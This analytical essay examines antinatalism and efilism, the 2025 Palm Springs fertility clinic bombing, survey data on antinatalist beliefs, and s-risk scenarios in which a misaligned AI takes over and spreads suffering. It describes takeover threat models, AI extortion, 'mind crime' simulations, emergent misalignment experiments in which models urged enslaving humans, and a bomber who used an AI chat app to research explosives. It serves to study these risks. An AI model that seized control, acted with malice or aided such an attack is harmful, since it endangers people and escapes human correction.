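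Including animals in the goal of extinction makes it much harder to avoid force. People can be persuaded not to have children, but deer cannot. Anyone who wants deer to die out for the deer's own sake has to sterilise or kill them without their consent. Efilists often discuss an imaginary red button that would end all life at once. The idea dates back to at least 1892, when the French animal rights activist Marie Huot told an interviewer that she would blow up the whole universe, herself included, if she ever had the means.

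Benatar agrees with efilists that it would be better if sentient life ended sooner, but calls it hubris for humans to take on the task, given their record. Les Knight, founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, also uses the word "hubris". Yet Knight wants people to phase out domestic animals before humans die out, and the philosopher Patricia MacCormack, another critic of efilism, would sterilise all farmed animals. Their position is defensible, because sterilising a cow prevents new lives without ending hers, and people are responsible for her being on a farm. But it means that antinatalists who insist on consent among humans accept some force towards other species.

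### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025 a 25-year-old man detonated a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself, injuring four other people and destroying the clinic's building. The FBI called it terrorism. Prosecutors said that "pro-mortalism, anti-natalism, and anti-pro-life ideology" had motivated him (U.S. Department of Justice, *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, press release, 4 June 2025). In a recording attributed to the bomber, which NPR had not verified, the speaker calls himself "anti-life" and describes fertility treatment as the epitome of pro-life ideology (NPR report, carried by Michigan Public, 2025).

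Prosecutors charged a second man, aged 32, with supplying materials for the bomb. He died in federal custody a few weeks after his arrest (Scripps News, *Man charged with supplying chemicals to Palm Springs fertility clinic bomber dies*), so the allegations were never tested at trial. Authorities said the two men had met in fringe online forums through their shared opposition to having children.

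The bomber called himself a promortalist, but Pozzoli classes him as an efilist because he hoped to rid the planet of life. Pozzoli adds that nobody had previously linked efilism to ideologically motivated violence. According to Gizmodo's *Reddit Bans Fringe Anti-Humanity Group After Attack on Palm Springs IVF Clinic*, the bomber was also grieving for a close friend and complained that platforms were censoring antinatalist content. Pozzoli emphasises that the bomber wanted attention, since he tried to livestream the attack and modelled his website on the writings of earlier attackers. It is therefore hard to say how much the philosophy contributed to the attack.

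Antinatalists publicly condemned the attack. The moderator of several Reddit forums, including r/antinatalism, called it "unjustifiable, incoherent, immoral, and disgusting", said that people should make their own reproductive decisions, and hoped the clinic would rebuild. Inmendham called it "stupid, dumb, pointless, and even show-offy". Reddit banned r/Efilism, which had about 12,000 members.

These condemnations are good evidence of what the people who made them think, but not of what everyone in the movement thinks. Gizmodo says that r/Efilism advocated violence. Pozzoli notes that the forum had rules against violent speech, though perhaps partly to satisfy Reddit, and that several prominent efilists have justified, played down or called for violence, often against pregnant women. The Independent reported that members of a milder antinatalist forum had been sharing examples of extreme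 posts for months, including talk of sending parents to concentration camps.

The attack made little sense even by the bomber's own standards, since it hurt and frightened people who already existed and had no prospect of ending the suffering he objected to. But it shows that a person can treat these ideas as a reason to kill. Investigators found that he had used an AI chat application to research explosives. Someone like him could not build a superintelligence, so at present the likelier danger is that AI helps him with an attack.

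### What surveys show

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports surveys of 2,507 people, made up of members of the British and American public and British students. Most wanted to prevent human extinction, but most did not share Parfit's view that losing everyone is uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that leaves a few survivors. More agreed with Parfit when the researchers described an extinction that caused less direct harm, or prompted them to think about the long-term consequences. This suggests that people react mainly to the killing, and pay more attention to the lost future when there is less killing. If so, a gentle extinction would reassure the public less than it reassures Benatar.

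Researchers have also measured agreement with antinatalism. In *What's up with anti-natalists?*, Schönegger (2021) surveyed 194 Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. They rated four statements from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). In *Dark personality traits and anti-natalist beliefs*, Meehan, Zeigler-Hill and Shackelford (2022) put the same statements to 448 American adults on a similar site. The table gives the average ratings.

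| Statement | Schönegger | Meehan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People who expect their child to have a miserable life should not have one | 3.20 | 3.73 |
| Humans do so much harm that it is wrong to have children | 2.93 | 3.03 |
| Benatar's asymmetry, set out in steps, makes it wrong to have children | 2.52 | 2.73 |
| Not existing is better because there is no suffering, so having children is wrong | 2.52 | 2.29 |

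Many people who love children would accept the first statement, so its high ratings are weak evidence of antinatalism. The result for the second is more striking, since people were on average close to neutral about whether human harmfulness makes having children wrong. But both samples consist of Americans who take online surveys for money, and people who agree with a statement in a survey may not live by it. Neither study estimates how many people are antinatalists.

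Schönegger also measured depression and the "dark triad" of personality traits, which are narcissism, psychopathy (low empathy and disregard for ordinary morality) and Machiavellianism (cynicism and a readiness to use other people). The questionnaires measure tendencies in the general population and do not diagnose anyone. Agreement with antinatalism correlated at 0.62 with psychopathy, 0.54 with depression, 0.49 with Machiavellianism and 0.29 with narcissism, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. These correlations are large for personality research. Depression statistically accounted for part of the link with psychopathy and Machiavellianism, but willingness to take risks made no difference.

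A follow-up with 99 of the same participants, about two months later and during the first Covid lockdowns, again found that psychopathy and Machiavellianism each correlated with antinatalism at about 0.5, but the correlation with narcissism disappeared. Overall agreement with antinatalism did not change significantly, despite the many deaths in the news.

Careless answering may have inflated some of these correlations, because people who tick high numbers without thinking will seem to agree with everything. Schönegger had excluded 82 people who could not summarise what they had read, and including them raised the correlation for narcissism from 0.29 to 0.47. Some inattentive participants probably remained. Meehan and colleagues screened their participants in several ways and divided each trait into parts. They still found that people with callous and hostile tendencies agreed more with the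 three stronger antinatalist statements, though the correlations were mostly between 0.25 and 0.5. People who saw the world as dangerous or dull were also more sympathetic to antinatalism.

Neither study had a question about whether killing would be an acceptable way to end humanity, so they cannot test Torres's claim that most pro-extinctionists reject it. The closest evidence comes from dilemmas that Schönegger included to disguise the purpose of the survey, such as whether to push a man in front of a trolley for the greater good. People who agreed more with antinatalism were more willing to sacrifice someone (a correlation of about 0.4). This fits the worry that some antinatalists would care less about the means, but sacrificing one imaginary stranger to save several others is very different from killing everyone. The participants were also members of the public responding to unfamiliar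 arguments. Committed antinatalists, many of whom are vegans who came to the view out of concern for animals, may be quite different.

Schönegger, Maier and Bastos ran four preregistered studies with 1,088 participants to build a more reliable questionnaire, because earlier work had relied on improvised questions. They report the results in *Introduction and validation of the Short Antinatalism Scale (S-ANS)*.

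A correlation with depression does not refute the arguments for antinatalism. A person's mood may explain why they find an argument convincing, but it does not affect whether the argument is sound. Schönegger mentions depressive realism, the theory that mildly depressed people see some things more accurately because they lack the usual optimistic bias. Epoché Magazine's *On Antinatalism and Depression* uses the same theory to defend antinatalism. The evidence for the theory is thin, because the effects are small and many of the experiments asked people to judge how much control a button had over a light, which has little to do with whether life is worth starting. Schönegger leans towards thinking that depression makes people worse judges of antinatalism, but says the data cannot settle the question.

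Findings about depression don't affect Benatar's asymmetry argument, because it makes no claim about how people feel. They could weaken his quality-of-life argument, which depends on distrusting what people say about their own lives. If Benatar can use psychology to discount cheerful reports, his critics can do the same with gloomy ones, and he would need independent evidence of how good lives are to show which reports are closer to the truth.

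## How much suffering a misaligned AI would leave behind

Someone who would accept a massacre to get an empty, painless world still needs the AI to leave such a world behind. As Knutsson points out, wild animals could survive and new minds could be created, so suffering could continue after humans are gone. The table sorts what an AI might do after taking over.

| What the AI does | Example | Suffering that remains |
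|---|---|---|
| Kills everyone and stops | It releases an engineered disease, then breaks down | Wild animals go on suffering |
| Expands with no sentient parts | Automatic factories turn planets into solar panels and computers that feel nothing | None, once Earth's animals are gone |
| Expands and runs minds that suffer | The factories depend on robots that feel pain and fear | Possibly far more than Earth has ever held |
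| Keeps people or animals for use | It keeps people to work in mines, or animals to experiment on | Depends on how many it keeps and how it treats them |

Only an AI that expands without using any sentient parts leads to the painless world, and only because it also kills the animals whose land it takes. One outcome can also follow another. For example, an AI might keep people as workers for 20 years and then replace them with robots, which might or might not suffer.

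Most misaligned AIs would have no reason to fill a star system with minds, but space is so large that if even a tiny share of an AI's activity involved suffering, the total could outweigh everything that has happened on Earth. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a trillion of them lived in agony, ten trillion minds would be suffering around that star, about 100 times the number of people who have ever lived.

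Sotala and Gloor call such a future an astronomical suffering outcome, and distinguish it from a net suffering outcome, in which unhappy lives outnumber happy ones. A classical utilitarian could accept astronomical suffering if enough happiness came with it, but a misaligned takeover might leave very little happiness.

### Why a capable AI would probably spread

Tomasik argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* that almost any goal would lead a sufficiently intelligent AI into space. In the standard toy example, an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible could make more of them from the metal of other planets. An AI with a more modest goal would still benefit from building supercomputers in space, because they would help it learn more and check that it had succeeded. Tomasik thinks this applies even to an AI whose only goal is to press its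 own reward button. It might spread to guard the button against aliens, or to find a way to fit in more presses before the stars burn out.

Some AIs would probably stay on Earth. A satisficer stops looking once it finds a plan that is good enough, such as one with a 95% chance of success. Tomasik thinks such an AI might kill everyone without colonising space. The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts this, because the first good-enough plan it found might use the resources of many planets. Tomasik answers that its designers could make it try simple plans first. They could also forbid it to colonise space, though the ban would have to survive the AI's changes to its own code.

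Other systems are too simple to leave the Earth. Swarms of assassination drones might kill many people, but Tomasik doubts that they could kill everyone, since people in submarines and bomb shelters could wait for them to run out of power. He thinks the most likely ways for something like AI to cause extinction without colonising space are destructive nanotechnology and intelligent pathogens. He argues that even an AI that terrorists built to destroy humanity would want large computers in space to verify that nobody was left.

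If Tomasik is right, most AIs clever enough to kill everyone would go on to expand, so a pro-extinctionist can't count on an AI killing everyone and then stopping. This argument depends on the AI pursuing its goals without limit, so it is weaker if Bales is right that AI systems will not seek power insatiably. Tomasik also says that the paperclip maximiser is almost certainly too simple, because a real AI might not be a single agent with one precise goal. However, if several AIs competed after a takeover, the ones that spread fastest would end up with the most resources, even if most had modest aims.

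### Workers that can suffer

Spreading through space doesn't hurt anyone by itself. DiGiovanni sorts s-risks into incidental ones, side effects of pursuing some other goal; agential ones, in which an intelligent being causes harm on purpose; and natural ones, which happen without anyone's involvement. The most discussed incidental s-risk after a takeover is that the programs and robots doing the AI's work could suffer.

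A subroutine is a part of a program that takes inputs, computes something and returns an output. A suffering subroutine is one that can suffer. Reducing Suffering's *What are suffering subroutines* counts people as subroutines too, since they also take in information, process it and act. On this view, people differ from simpler subroutines only in degree.

An AI that mined asteroids with a million robots would need each robot to notice when its drill was overheating, stop, and avoid repeating the mistake. Pain does this job in animals. Sotala and Gloor suggest that pain may be the simplest solution, because evolution arrived at it. If it were also the most efficient, an AI might build it into its workers. People evolved to feel empathy because they had to get along with one another, but an AI with no rivals would have no such reason to care how its robots felt.

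The robots might not have pleasures to make up for the pain. Sotala and Gloor draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson, who proposed that negative and positive emotions serve different purposes. Fear makes an animal run and disgust makes it get rid of something, while joy makes it play, which builds skills, strength and friendships over time. An AI that supplied everything its robots needed would have a use for quick reactions to danger but much less use for play, so it might give them negative emotions but few positive ones.

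The fact that evolution produced pain is weak evidence that a designer would, because evolution had to build on existing nervous systems, whereas an engineer can start again. A car can detect an overheating engine and cut its power without feeling anything. But such a sensor handles only the faults that somebody foresaw, and a robot on an unfamiliar asteroid would have to cope with surprises. Tomasik finds it plausible that robots using algorithms similar to those of animals would feel something like stress and fear. He adds that an AI could switch off a robot's physical pain before sending it into battle, but the robot might still find it extremely distressing to lose its head if that stopped it from serving the AI's goals.

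How many such workers would suffer depends on how simple a mind can be and still suffer, which Sotala and Gloor call a central unresolved problem. *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, an s-risk research group, raises the possibility that automated stock trading is already somewhat conscious. If programs that simple can suffer, an AI that ignored suffering would create a great deal of it by accident. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, as Thomas Metzinger has argued, it would be rarer.

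Sotala and Gloor describe three ways an AI might come to run such workers. It might not care about suffering at all, because attempts to give it human values had failed. Its makers might have taught it to care only about humans and sufficiently similar minds, which would exclude a mining robot. Or it might be a classical utilitarian that wants to colonise space quickly. Bostrom once estimated that each second of delay in colonising space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. At that rate, a year spent designing painless robots would lose about 3 × 10²¹ potential lives, so the AI might send robots that suffer instead.

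### Simulations of conscious beings

An AI might want to know how people behave, perhaps to predict what the remaining humans would do or what aliens might be like. Bostrom pointed out that it could simulate human beings in enough detail to make them conscious, put them in various situations, and destroy them once it had its answer. He called this "mind crime". An AI studying how people react to famine, for example, would learn most from simulated people who were really starving.

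An AI could also simulate the history of life to estimate how often intelligent life evolves. Each faithful simulation of the Earth would repeat the suffering of every animal that has ever lived. Tomasik expects scientific research of this sort to cause more suffering than the AI's workers would. He cites the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram, who argues that the only way to learn what some complex systems will do is to run them step by step. If brains and ecosystems are like that, the AI might need large numbers of detailed simulations.

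Tomasik also describes limits on simulation. Simulating a planet exactly seems to require a computer at least as large as the planet, so an AI with billions of planets could simulate at most billions of worlds in that much detail. To simulate more, it would have to leave things out. Ecologists already use very crude models with reasonable success, and such models might contain no suffering. The amount of suffering would depend largely on which details the AI left out. Tomasik imagines it modelling most of a planet roughly but simulating the organisms down to their cells, which would save a lot of computing power but still include the animals' brains, and so possibly their suffering.

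Unlike mining, research also comes to an end, because an AI that has learned how famines affect people has no reason to starve them again. But Gloor has suggested that an AI with an easily satisfied goal, such as protecting a single paperclip, would have far more resources to spare for such research than one that was using everything to make paperclips. An AI with a harmless goal could therefore still cause a lot of suffering through its research.

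### Threats and malice

An AI could also cause suffering on purpose, most plausibly during a conflict with another powerful AI. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives an example of how such a conflict might begin. Two AIs are bargaining over a resource, and each can lock its successor into demanding 60% of it. Because each takes a while to verify what the other has done, both may commit before finding out that the other has done the same. The demands then add up to 120%, and neither can back down, even if both would have preferred an even split to a war.

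A war between machines might hurt nobody if the machines couldn't feel, but extortion could be worse. One AI might care about preventing suffering because its makers succeeded in giving it human values, while a misaligned AI wants some of its resources. Sotala and Gloor suggest that the misaligned AI could create large numbers of suffering minds, or threaten to, unless the other gave way. An AI known to give in would attract more threats, but if it refused, its opponent might carry out the threat to show it was serious.

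Extortion through threats of suffering needs at least two powerful agents, one of which cares about suffering. A single misaligned AI that had defeated everyone would have nobody left on Earth to extort, so extortion is less likely after a complete takeover by one AI than in a world shared by several AIs, some of them aligned. The AI being extorted must also believe that the threatened minds are conscious, which might be hard to prove even for a superintelligence.

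Malice could also lead an AI to cause suffering, even outside bargaining or conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* explains that the group now also studies spite, sadism and a desire to punish as possible motives. If AI is going to be misaligned, the group would prefer it to be indifferent to people rather than malicious, and to stay on Earth rather than spread through space. An indifferent AI would cause suffering only where that was useful to it, while a sadistic one would want to cause as much as it could.

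### Whether a weaker AI would cause more suffering

An AI that kept people or animals alive would probably do so because it needed them. According to a 2026 argument, this makes a weaker misaligned superintelligence worse than a stronger one, provided both are strong enough to win.

The first reason is that a stronger AI would win faster. With advanced nanotechnology, it might kill everyone within hours or days, before most people understood what was happening. A weaker AI would have to use cruder methods, and the war might last for years, with people suffering hunger, injury and terror throughout.

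The second reason is that a weaker AI would have more use for living bodies. People farm animals because nobody can yet make meat, leather and many other products as cheaply without them. If they could, they would stop farming most of the animals. Likewise, an AI might make people work for it if it could not yet build good enough robots, or experiment on them if it could not simulate them. Its goals might also involve something resembling people, since its makers trained it on human tasks. A very capable AI could build substitutes, but a weaker one might have to use real people and alter them to suit its purposes, much as breeders have given some dogs bodies that cause them chronic pain.

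The main objection is that a weaker AI might fail. A failed takeover, or one that did a lot of visible damage before it succeeded, could persuade governments to take precautions that prevent a worse disaster later. The reply is that the argument compares only AIs that win, so it can be true even if a weaker AI is less dangerous overall. That is correct, but it means the argument alone doesn't settle which AI to hope for. Suppose a weaker AI wins one time in five and a stronger one nine times in ten. The weaker one is then the greater danger only if it causes more than 4.5 times as much suffering when it wins. This calculation also leaves out the value of the warning, which depends on whether people would act on it.

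Once a weaker AI had won, it could improve itself until it no longer needed people, and the misery of the early years would end. If it then spread through space with workers that suffered, their suffering could go on for billions of years and far exceed that of a ten-year war. The difference between weak and strong AIs therefore matters most if expansion turns out to be painless, because the war and its aftermath would then account for nearly all the suffering. It matters least if the AI wants suffering for its own sake, because a weak AI with that goal would become a strong one. A strong AI's substitutes for people may also suffer if they resemble people closely enough.

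### The case for a painless expansion

Tomasik takes the risks seriously, but he also gives some of the best reasons to think an AI could spread through the universe without much suffering. Setting up a paperclip factory on a new planet takes adaptable intelligence, but running it may not. Simple machines could repeat the same steps for centuries, with few accidents and no hunger, predators or disease. A few intelligent supervisors might be enough, and factories built with nanotechnology might need even fewer.

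The philosopher Susan Schneider makes a similar argument about the AI itself. People consciously attend to new tasks, such as learning to drive, but an experienced driver can follow a familiar road with hardly a thought. A superintelligence would already be an expert at everything, so it might find it more efficient to do without consciousness. Tomasik is sympathetic to the general idea but thinks some work would always be new. He expects a paperclip-making AI to devote at least a few planets' worth of computing to science, strategy and preparing for aliens.

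That exception may be larger than it sounds. If an AI controlled a billion planets and used three of them for thinking, only about one part in 300 million of its territory could contain minds. But Earth's animals live in a thin layer on its surface, and three whole planets of computers might run far more minds than there are animals on Earth. Tomasik's argument is a good reason to think that most of what the AI did would be painless, but not that the total suffering would be small.

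A second reason for optimism is that few possible goals have anything to do with conscious beings. If describing one that does takes 200 more binary digits than describing a goal about paperclips, and each extra digit halves the chance that an AI ends up with it, that goal would be about 10⁶⁰ times less likely than the paperclip goal. At those odds, even an AI that tortures people for its own sake would hardly be worth worrying about.

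But developers train AI systems on human writing, to do things for people, and when the training goes wrong the resulting goals tend to be related to the intended ones rather than random. The research page of the Center on Long-Term Risk describes an experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure computer code. The models then behaved badly on unrelated questions in up to half of cases. Their answers included malicious advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. In another experiment on the same page, training GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes in things like music and architecture led it to give misaligned answers about 16% of the time.

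These results show that something like malice can appear without anyone intending it, so a malicious AI is much more likely than the calculation about random goals suggests. They don't show how likely one is, because a chatbot that says nasty things may have no lasting goals. The argument about random goals also doesn't make suffering workers or simulations less likely, since an AI that cared only about paperclips could create both to make more paperclips. Getting an AI's goals almost right may carry its own risks, because the resulting future would have more minds in it.

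### What research can tell us about suffering in machines

All the mechanisms that involve digital minds assume that a computer can suffer. In *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, McClelland (2026) argues that a system can suffer only if it is conscious and has valenced states, meaning states that would feel good or bad. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) likewise points out that a conscious system would not suffer if none of its experiences felt bad.

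McClelland thinks nobody will be able to tell in the foreseeable future whether an AI is conscious. Some philosophers believe only living things can be conscious, while others believe the right computation would be enough, and they disagree about what would count as evidence. He argues that valence is easier to study. Sharks lack the cells needed to tell colours apart, so we know they don't experience colour, whether or not they are conscious. Likewise, if researchers could show that a robot had no valenced states, they would know it couldn't suffer.

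Researchers have begun to look for valenced states, such as pain and pleasure, in language models. One team found what it calls "functional emotions" in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 but did not claim that the model felt them. Another found that models would make trade-offs when told that some options came with pain or pleasure. A third gave models a way to leave conversations and found patterns in which ones they left. McClelland calls this work provocative but doubts that it shows valenced states. A model trained on human writing may have learned to respond as though it disliked something, or may be playing a character who does. It is also unclear what pain or anger would be in something without a body.

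*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) combines evidence from many theories of consciousness and concludes that the evidence is against the language models of 2024 being conscious, though not decisively. The evidence is much stronger against consciousness in ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

Even if we knew whether today's models can suffer, we would know little about robots that a superintelligence might design decades from now for its own purposes. Valence research could perhaps identify designs that can't suffer, but nobody could make a hostile AI use them. It is also hard to say how many minds a system would contain. Metzinger worries that anyone who could copy conscious programs and run them at high speed could multiply suffering very quickly. In the survey by Caviola and Saad, the median expert expected digital minds to collectively match the capacity for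 welfare of a trillion humans within ten years of the first one's creation. These forecasts mostly concern minds that people make, but they suggest how fast the number of minds could grow once somebody knew how to make them.

Even if no computer can feel anything, living things could still suffer after a takeover. The AI might keep people or animals alive, and Tomasik thinks it might also recreate the conditions of other planets in laboratories to see whether life emerges. Any animals that evolved there could suffer as animals on Earth do.

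## Whether a human-led or an AI-led future would contain more suffering

A misaligned AI could cause enormous suffering and still cause less than people would. In a human-led future, people steer events by values they have chosen, while in an AI-led future, AI systems that people do not control steer them. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) treats both humans and misaligned AI as possible sources of suffering on a cosmic scale, because either might colonise space, so someone who cares mainly about suffering has to compare the two.

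### Pessimism about people is not enough

Suppose a human-led future would contain 1,000 units of happiness and 100 units of suffering, and an AI-led future would contain no happiness and 60 units of suffering. A person with trade ratio *k* values the human-led future at 1,000 − 100*k* and the AI-led future at −60*k*. The human-led future has 1,000 more units of happiness and 40 more units of suffering, so the AI-led future is better for this person only if *k* is above 1,000 ÷ 40, or 25.

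| Trade ratio | Human-led future | AI-led future | Empty world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +900 | −60 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | −600 | 0 |
| 20 | −1,000 | −1,200 | 0 |
| 25 | −1,500 | −1,500 | 0 |
| 50 | −4,000 | −3,000 | 0 |

An empty world is better than the AI-led future at any trade ratio, and better than the human-led future at any ratio above 10. Someone with a ratio of 20 would therefore prefer an empty world to either future, but should still prefer the human-led future to the AI-led one. An empty world may not be an option, though, because an AI capable of killing everyone would probably go on to expand, possibly with minds that suffer.

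The figure of 60 is also very uncertain. If the AI-led future instead has a 70% chance of containing no suffering and a 30% chance of containing 400 units, it would probably be painless, but its expected suffering is 120 units. The human-led future, with 100 units, is then better at every trade ratio, and even an absolute negative utilitarian, who ignores happiness, should prefer it.

*Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* recommends thinking about the long-term future in terms of how much good a person requires for each unit of bad, which is close to the trade ratio, and how much good they expect for each unit of bad. These two numbers are enough to compare a human-led future with an empty world. In the paper's example, people expect ten units of happiness for each unit of suffering, so anyone who requires more than ten should prefer the empty world. Comparing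 the human-led future with a takeover also requires an estimate of what the AI would do.

Trade ratios above 25 may be less rare than they sound. Experiments in *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) suggest that ordinary people on average give suffering more weight than happiness, and that the gap widens as the imagined population grows. In a pilot study, answers to some questions about foreign worlds implied a ratio of about 100 to 1. But people find it hard to picture such large populations, so their answers are a weak guide to what they would think after reflection.

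### Tomasik's made-up estimates

Tomasik tried to quantify this comparison in his essay on AI and future suffering, written in 2014 and last revised in 2019. He calls the numbers made up, and the units are arbitrary. Negative numbers stand for suffering and positive ones for suffering prevented. He uses "rogue AI" to mean a misaligned AI that has taken control and "human-inspired AI" to mean one that pursues human values.

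| Source | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering subroutines, such as robot workers | −20 | −30 |
| Laboratory experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Behaviour that people would regard as crazy or extreme | −10? | none listed |
| Wild animals that environmentalists insist on preserving | none listed | −0.2 |
| Environmentalists' simulations of nature | none listed | −3 |
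| Simulations that people value for their own sake | none listed | −100 |
| Sadists with access to computing power | none listed | −15 |
| Unforeseen ways to make the universe larger or longer-lasting | −100 | −70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | none listed | +50 |
| Total | −210 | −228.2 |

Tomasik expects human empathy to make experiments less cruel, as it has led researchers to reduce the pain of laboratory animals. Empathy might also lead to kinder designs for subroutines, but he still gives the human-inspired AI the worse score on subroutines, because human values are varied and need constant computation, whereas a paperclip needs none once it is made.

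The largest source of suffering that Tomasik attributes only to humans is simulations. He imagines violent video games with conscious monsters, and a simulated party where nobody notices the spiders eating insects on the ceiling. He doesn't think most simulations would contain intense suffering, but people might run so many that a small share of bad ones would matter a great deal. He also thinks humans are both more empathetic and more sadistic than most AIs would be.

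On these numbers, the rogue AI causes about 8% less suffering. Later in the essay, however, Tomasik writes that his first guess may favour the human-inspired AI. Perhaps he changed the list but not the later passage. He warns that the analysis has "huge error bars" and that the considerations he left out might matter more than those he included.

Changing one entry can reverse the result. If people agreed to keep suffering out of half of their simulations, the human total would improve to about −178, which is better than the rogue AI's. The rogue AI's total would also change if its goal were to minimise something, such as cancer, instead of maximising something. Such an AI would prefer a smaller universe, so Tomasik suggests changing the −100 entry to +50, which brings its total to −60. He guesses that minimisers are less common than maximisers, but does not know by how much.

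The list also leaves out happiness. If the human-inspired future contained 1,000 units of happiness and the rogue AI's contained none, a gap of 18.2 units of suffering would favour the rogue AI only if one unit of suffering outweighed more than about 55 units of happiness. Tomasik's numbers therefore give people a reason to prefer a takeover only if they give happiness almost no weight, and even then the difference is much smaller than his uncertainty.

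Tomasik is more confident about brain emulations, which are computer copies of human brains. He thinks they would almost certainly want to colonise space, would not be pure minimisers, and would share some human cruelty. He therefore expects a reckless race to build emulations to cause more suffering than a future in which people take their time and altruists have more influence.

### Near misses

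In a near miss, an AI's goals come close to human values but differ in a way that causes great suffering. An AI with the goal of making paperclips would create minds only when they helped it do that, but one that had almost learned to value people might fill galaxies with them.

One of two examples in an essay on Tomasik's website, Reducing Suffering, is SignFlip, in which an AI has a perfect description of what people value and orders to achieve as much of it as possible. An error turns a plus sign into a minus sign, and the AI sets out to achieve as little of it as possible. Such an AI would spread torment through every galaxy it could reach. Tomasik hopes this is unrealistic, because engineers could use memory that corrects its own errors and have several teams write down the goals independently.

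But small slips sometimes reverse a message. In 2016, hackers sent a fake security warning to the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. A member of the campaign's IT staff meant to call the email illegitimate but typed "legitimate", and the hackers got into the chairman's account. Neither a correct reply nor gibberish would have done any harm.

In the second example, MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to create as many happy beings as it can. The AI's idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, or it leaves out detail to save computing power, and the beings it creates suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. The suffering would be far less concentrated than in SignFlip because the AI isn't trying to cause it, but it could still fill a large part of the universe.

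Good intentions can backfire when an AI narrowly misses the intended goal. Suppose animal advocates persuade everyone that cows matter, and the AI then tries to fill space with happy cows instead of happy people but gets their minds wrong, so that they suffer. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so simulating a cow might take about 1/28 of the computing power, and the AI could simulate about 28 cows for every person. Anyone who thinks a cow's suffering matters more than 1/28 as much as a human's should consider this result worse than if the advocates had stayed silent.

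Reducing Suffering compares near-miss risk to the Laffer curve, on which tax rates of 0% and 100% both raise no revenue. Without alignment research, AI would end up with goals unrelated to people, and near misses would be rare. If the research succeeded completely, there would be none. The risk is highest somewhere in between, so further research raises the risk if we are before the peak and lowers it if we are past the peak.

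Nobody knows what degree of alignment would lead to the most suffering, but AI with goals unrelated to human ones, which would carry less of this risk, is probably out of reach. Commercial training on human writing already tends to give AI systems goals related to human ones, even when the training goes wrong. If developers will get that far anyway, stopping alignment research would be a bad way to avoid near misses, because it would leave AI partly aligned, where the risk of suffering is high.

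Tomasik thinks a near miss is much less likely if people remain in control, since they would notice that the simulated people were miserable and fix the problem. Research that helps people correct an AI or switch it off therefore reduces the risk on either side of the peak, but research that teaches an AI more about human values without making it easier to correct could increase the risk.

Tomasik also gives a calculation of how teaching AI to oppose suffering could backfire. Suppose the future would normally contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. Teaching an AI to prevent suffering could then remove at most that millionth, whereas a sign flip that made the AI maximize suffering would create nearly all of the possible suffering. On these numbers, the expected harm outweighs the expected benefit if the teaching has more than a one in a million chance of causing a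 sign flip. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and does not conclude that concern for suffering is harmful. It assumes that a mistake could produce close to the worst possible outcome, but most mistakes would produce something much milder.

Tomasik is also unsure whether near misses are worse overall than other outcomes. An AI that had learned most of what people value might avoid creating beings who are eaten alive or tortured, but a paperclip maximiser would run simulations of such beings whenever they were useful to it. An AI that misunderstood consciousness might create fewer conscious beings than a well-aligned one would. He worries most about SignFlip and more realistic cases like it, because even a small chance of something so bad could outweigh everything else.

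### What people might do with the future

The growth of factory farming gives some support to the view that a human-led future would be bad. DiGiovanni points out that technology can multiply suffering even while it improves the average human life. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that there are three or four farmed land animals and about 13 farmed fish alive for each living person, and that 93% of farmed animals live on factory farms.

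Digital minds could fare even worse than farm animals, because they may seem stranger to people and have no faces or cries to arouse sympathy. A company that ran a billion of them would save money by ignoring how they felt, and customers would see only the finished work. If one person in 10,000 would enjoy tormenting a conscious simulation, a population of ten billion would include a million such people, and with enough computing power each of them could torment thousands of simulations.

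Cruel rulers could do more damage than private sadists. A dictator who controlled advanced AI might never lose power or even die. Most people don't want to torture anyone forever, but many Christians and Muslims have believed that eternal torment is a just punishment for most of humanity. Tomasik worries about what might happen if such beliefs spread among people with the power to act on them.

A human-led future would also depend on whose values an AI learned. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* warns that aligning powerful AI with present values could make society's moral blind spots permanent. An essay from the Sentience Institute gives further reasons to doubt that human expansion would be good: deliberate harm, threats, and the widening gap between beings that have power and beings that can suffer.

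On the other hand, people are capable of empathy, which a misaligned AI might lack. Tomasik thinks the similarity of human brains also limits how bad human values can become. It is hard to imagine most people wanting to create as much suffering as possible, but an AI with a slightly wrong goal would have no human instincts to stop it from doing so.

People can also correct their mistakes, whereas nobody could campaign against the practices of a misaligned AI that controlled the world. Factory farming has grown for decades, but campaigners have exposed it, and plant-based or laboratory-grown meat may eventually be cheaper than farmed meat. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think it more likely than not that people will farm far fewer animals in the future, though they admit this isn't guaranteed.

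A human-led future would also include some people who care a great deal about suffering. Even if they were few, they could bargain with others to avoid the worst practices, for example by supporting space colonisation on condition that simulations contained no agony. If avoiding agony took 1% of the available resources, many people with no special interest in suffering might agree. Sotala and Gloor argue that a superintelligence could help prevent suffering on an astronomical scale as well as cause it, but it would help prevent it only if somebody had given it that aim.

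The case for a human-led future is therefore strongest if people stay able to argue and change course, and weakest if a small group seizes power or people lock in their values early. Factory farming shows that changing course can take a very long time. If people spread through space while still indifferent to digital minds, they might do far more harm before they stopped than they have ever done to animals.

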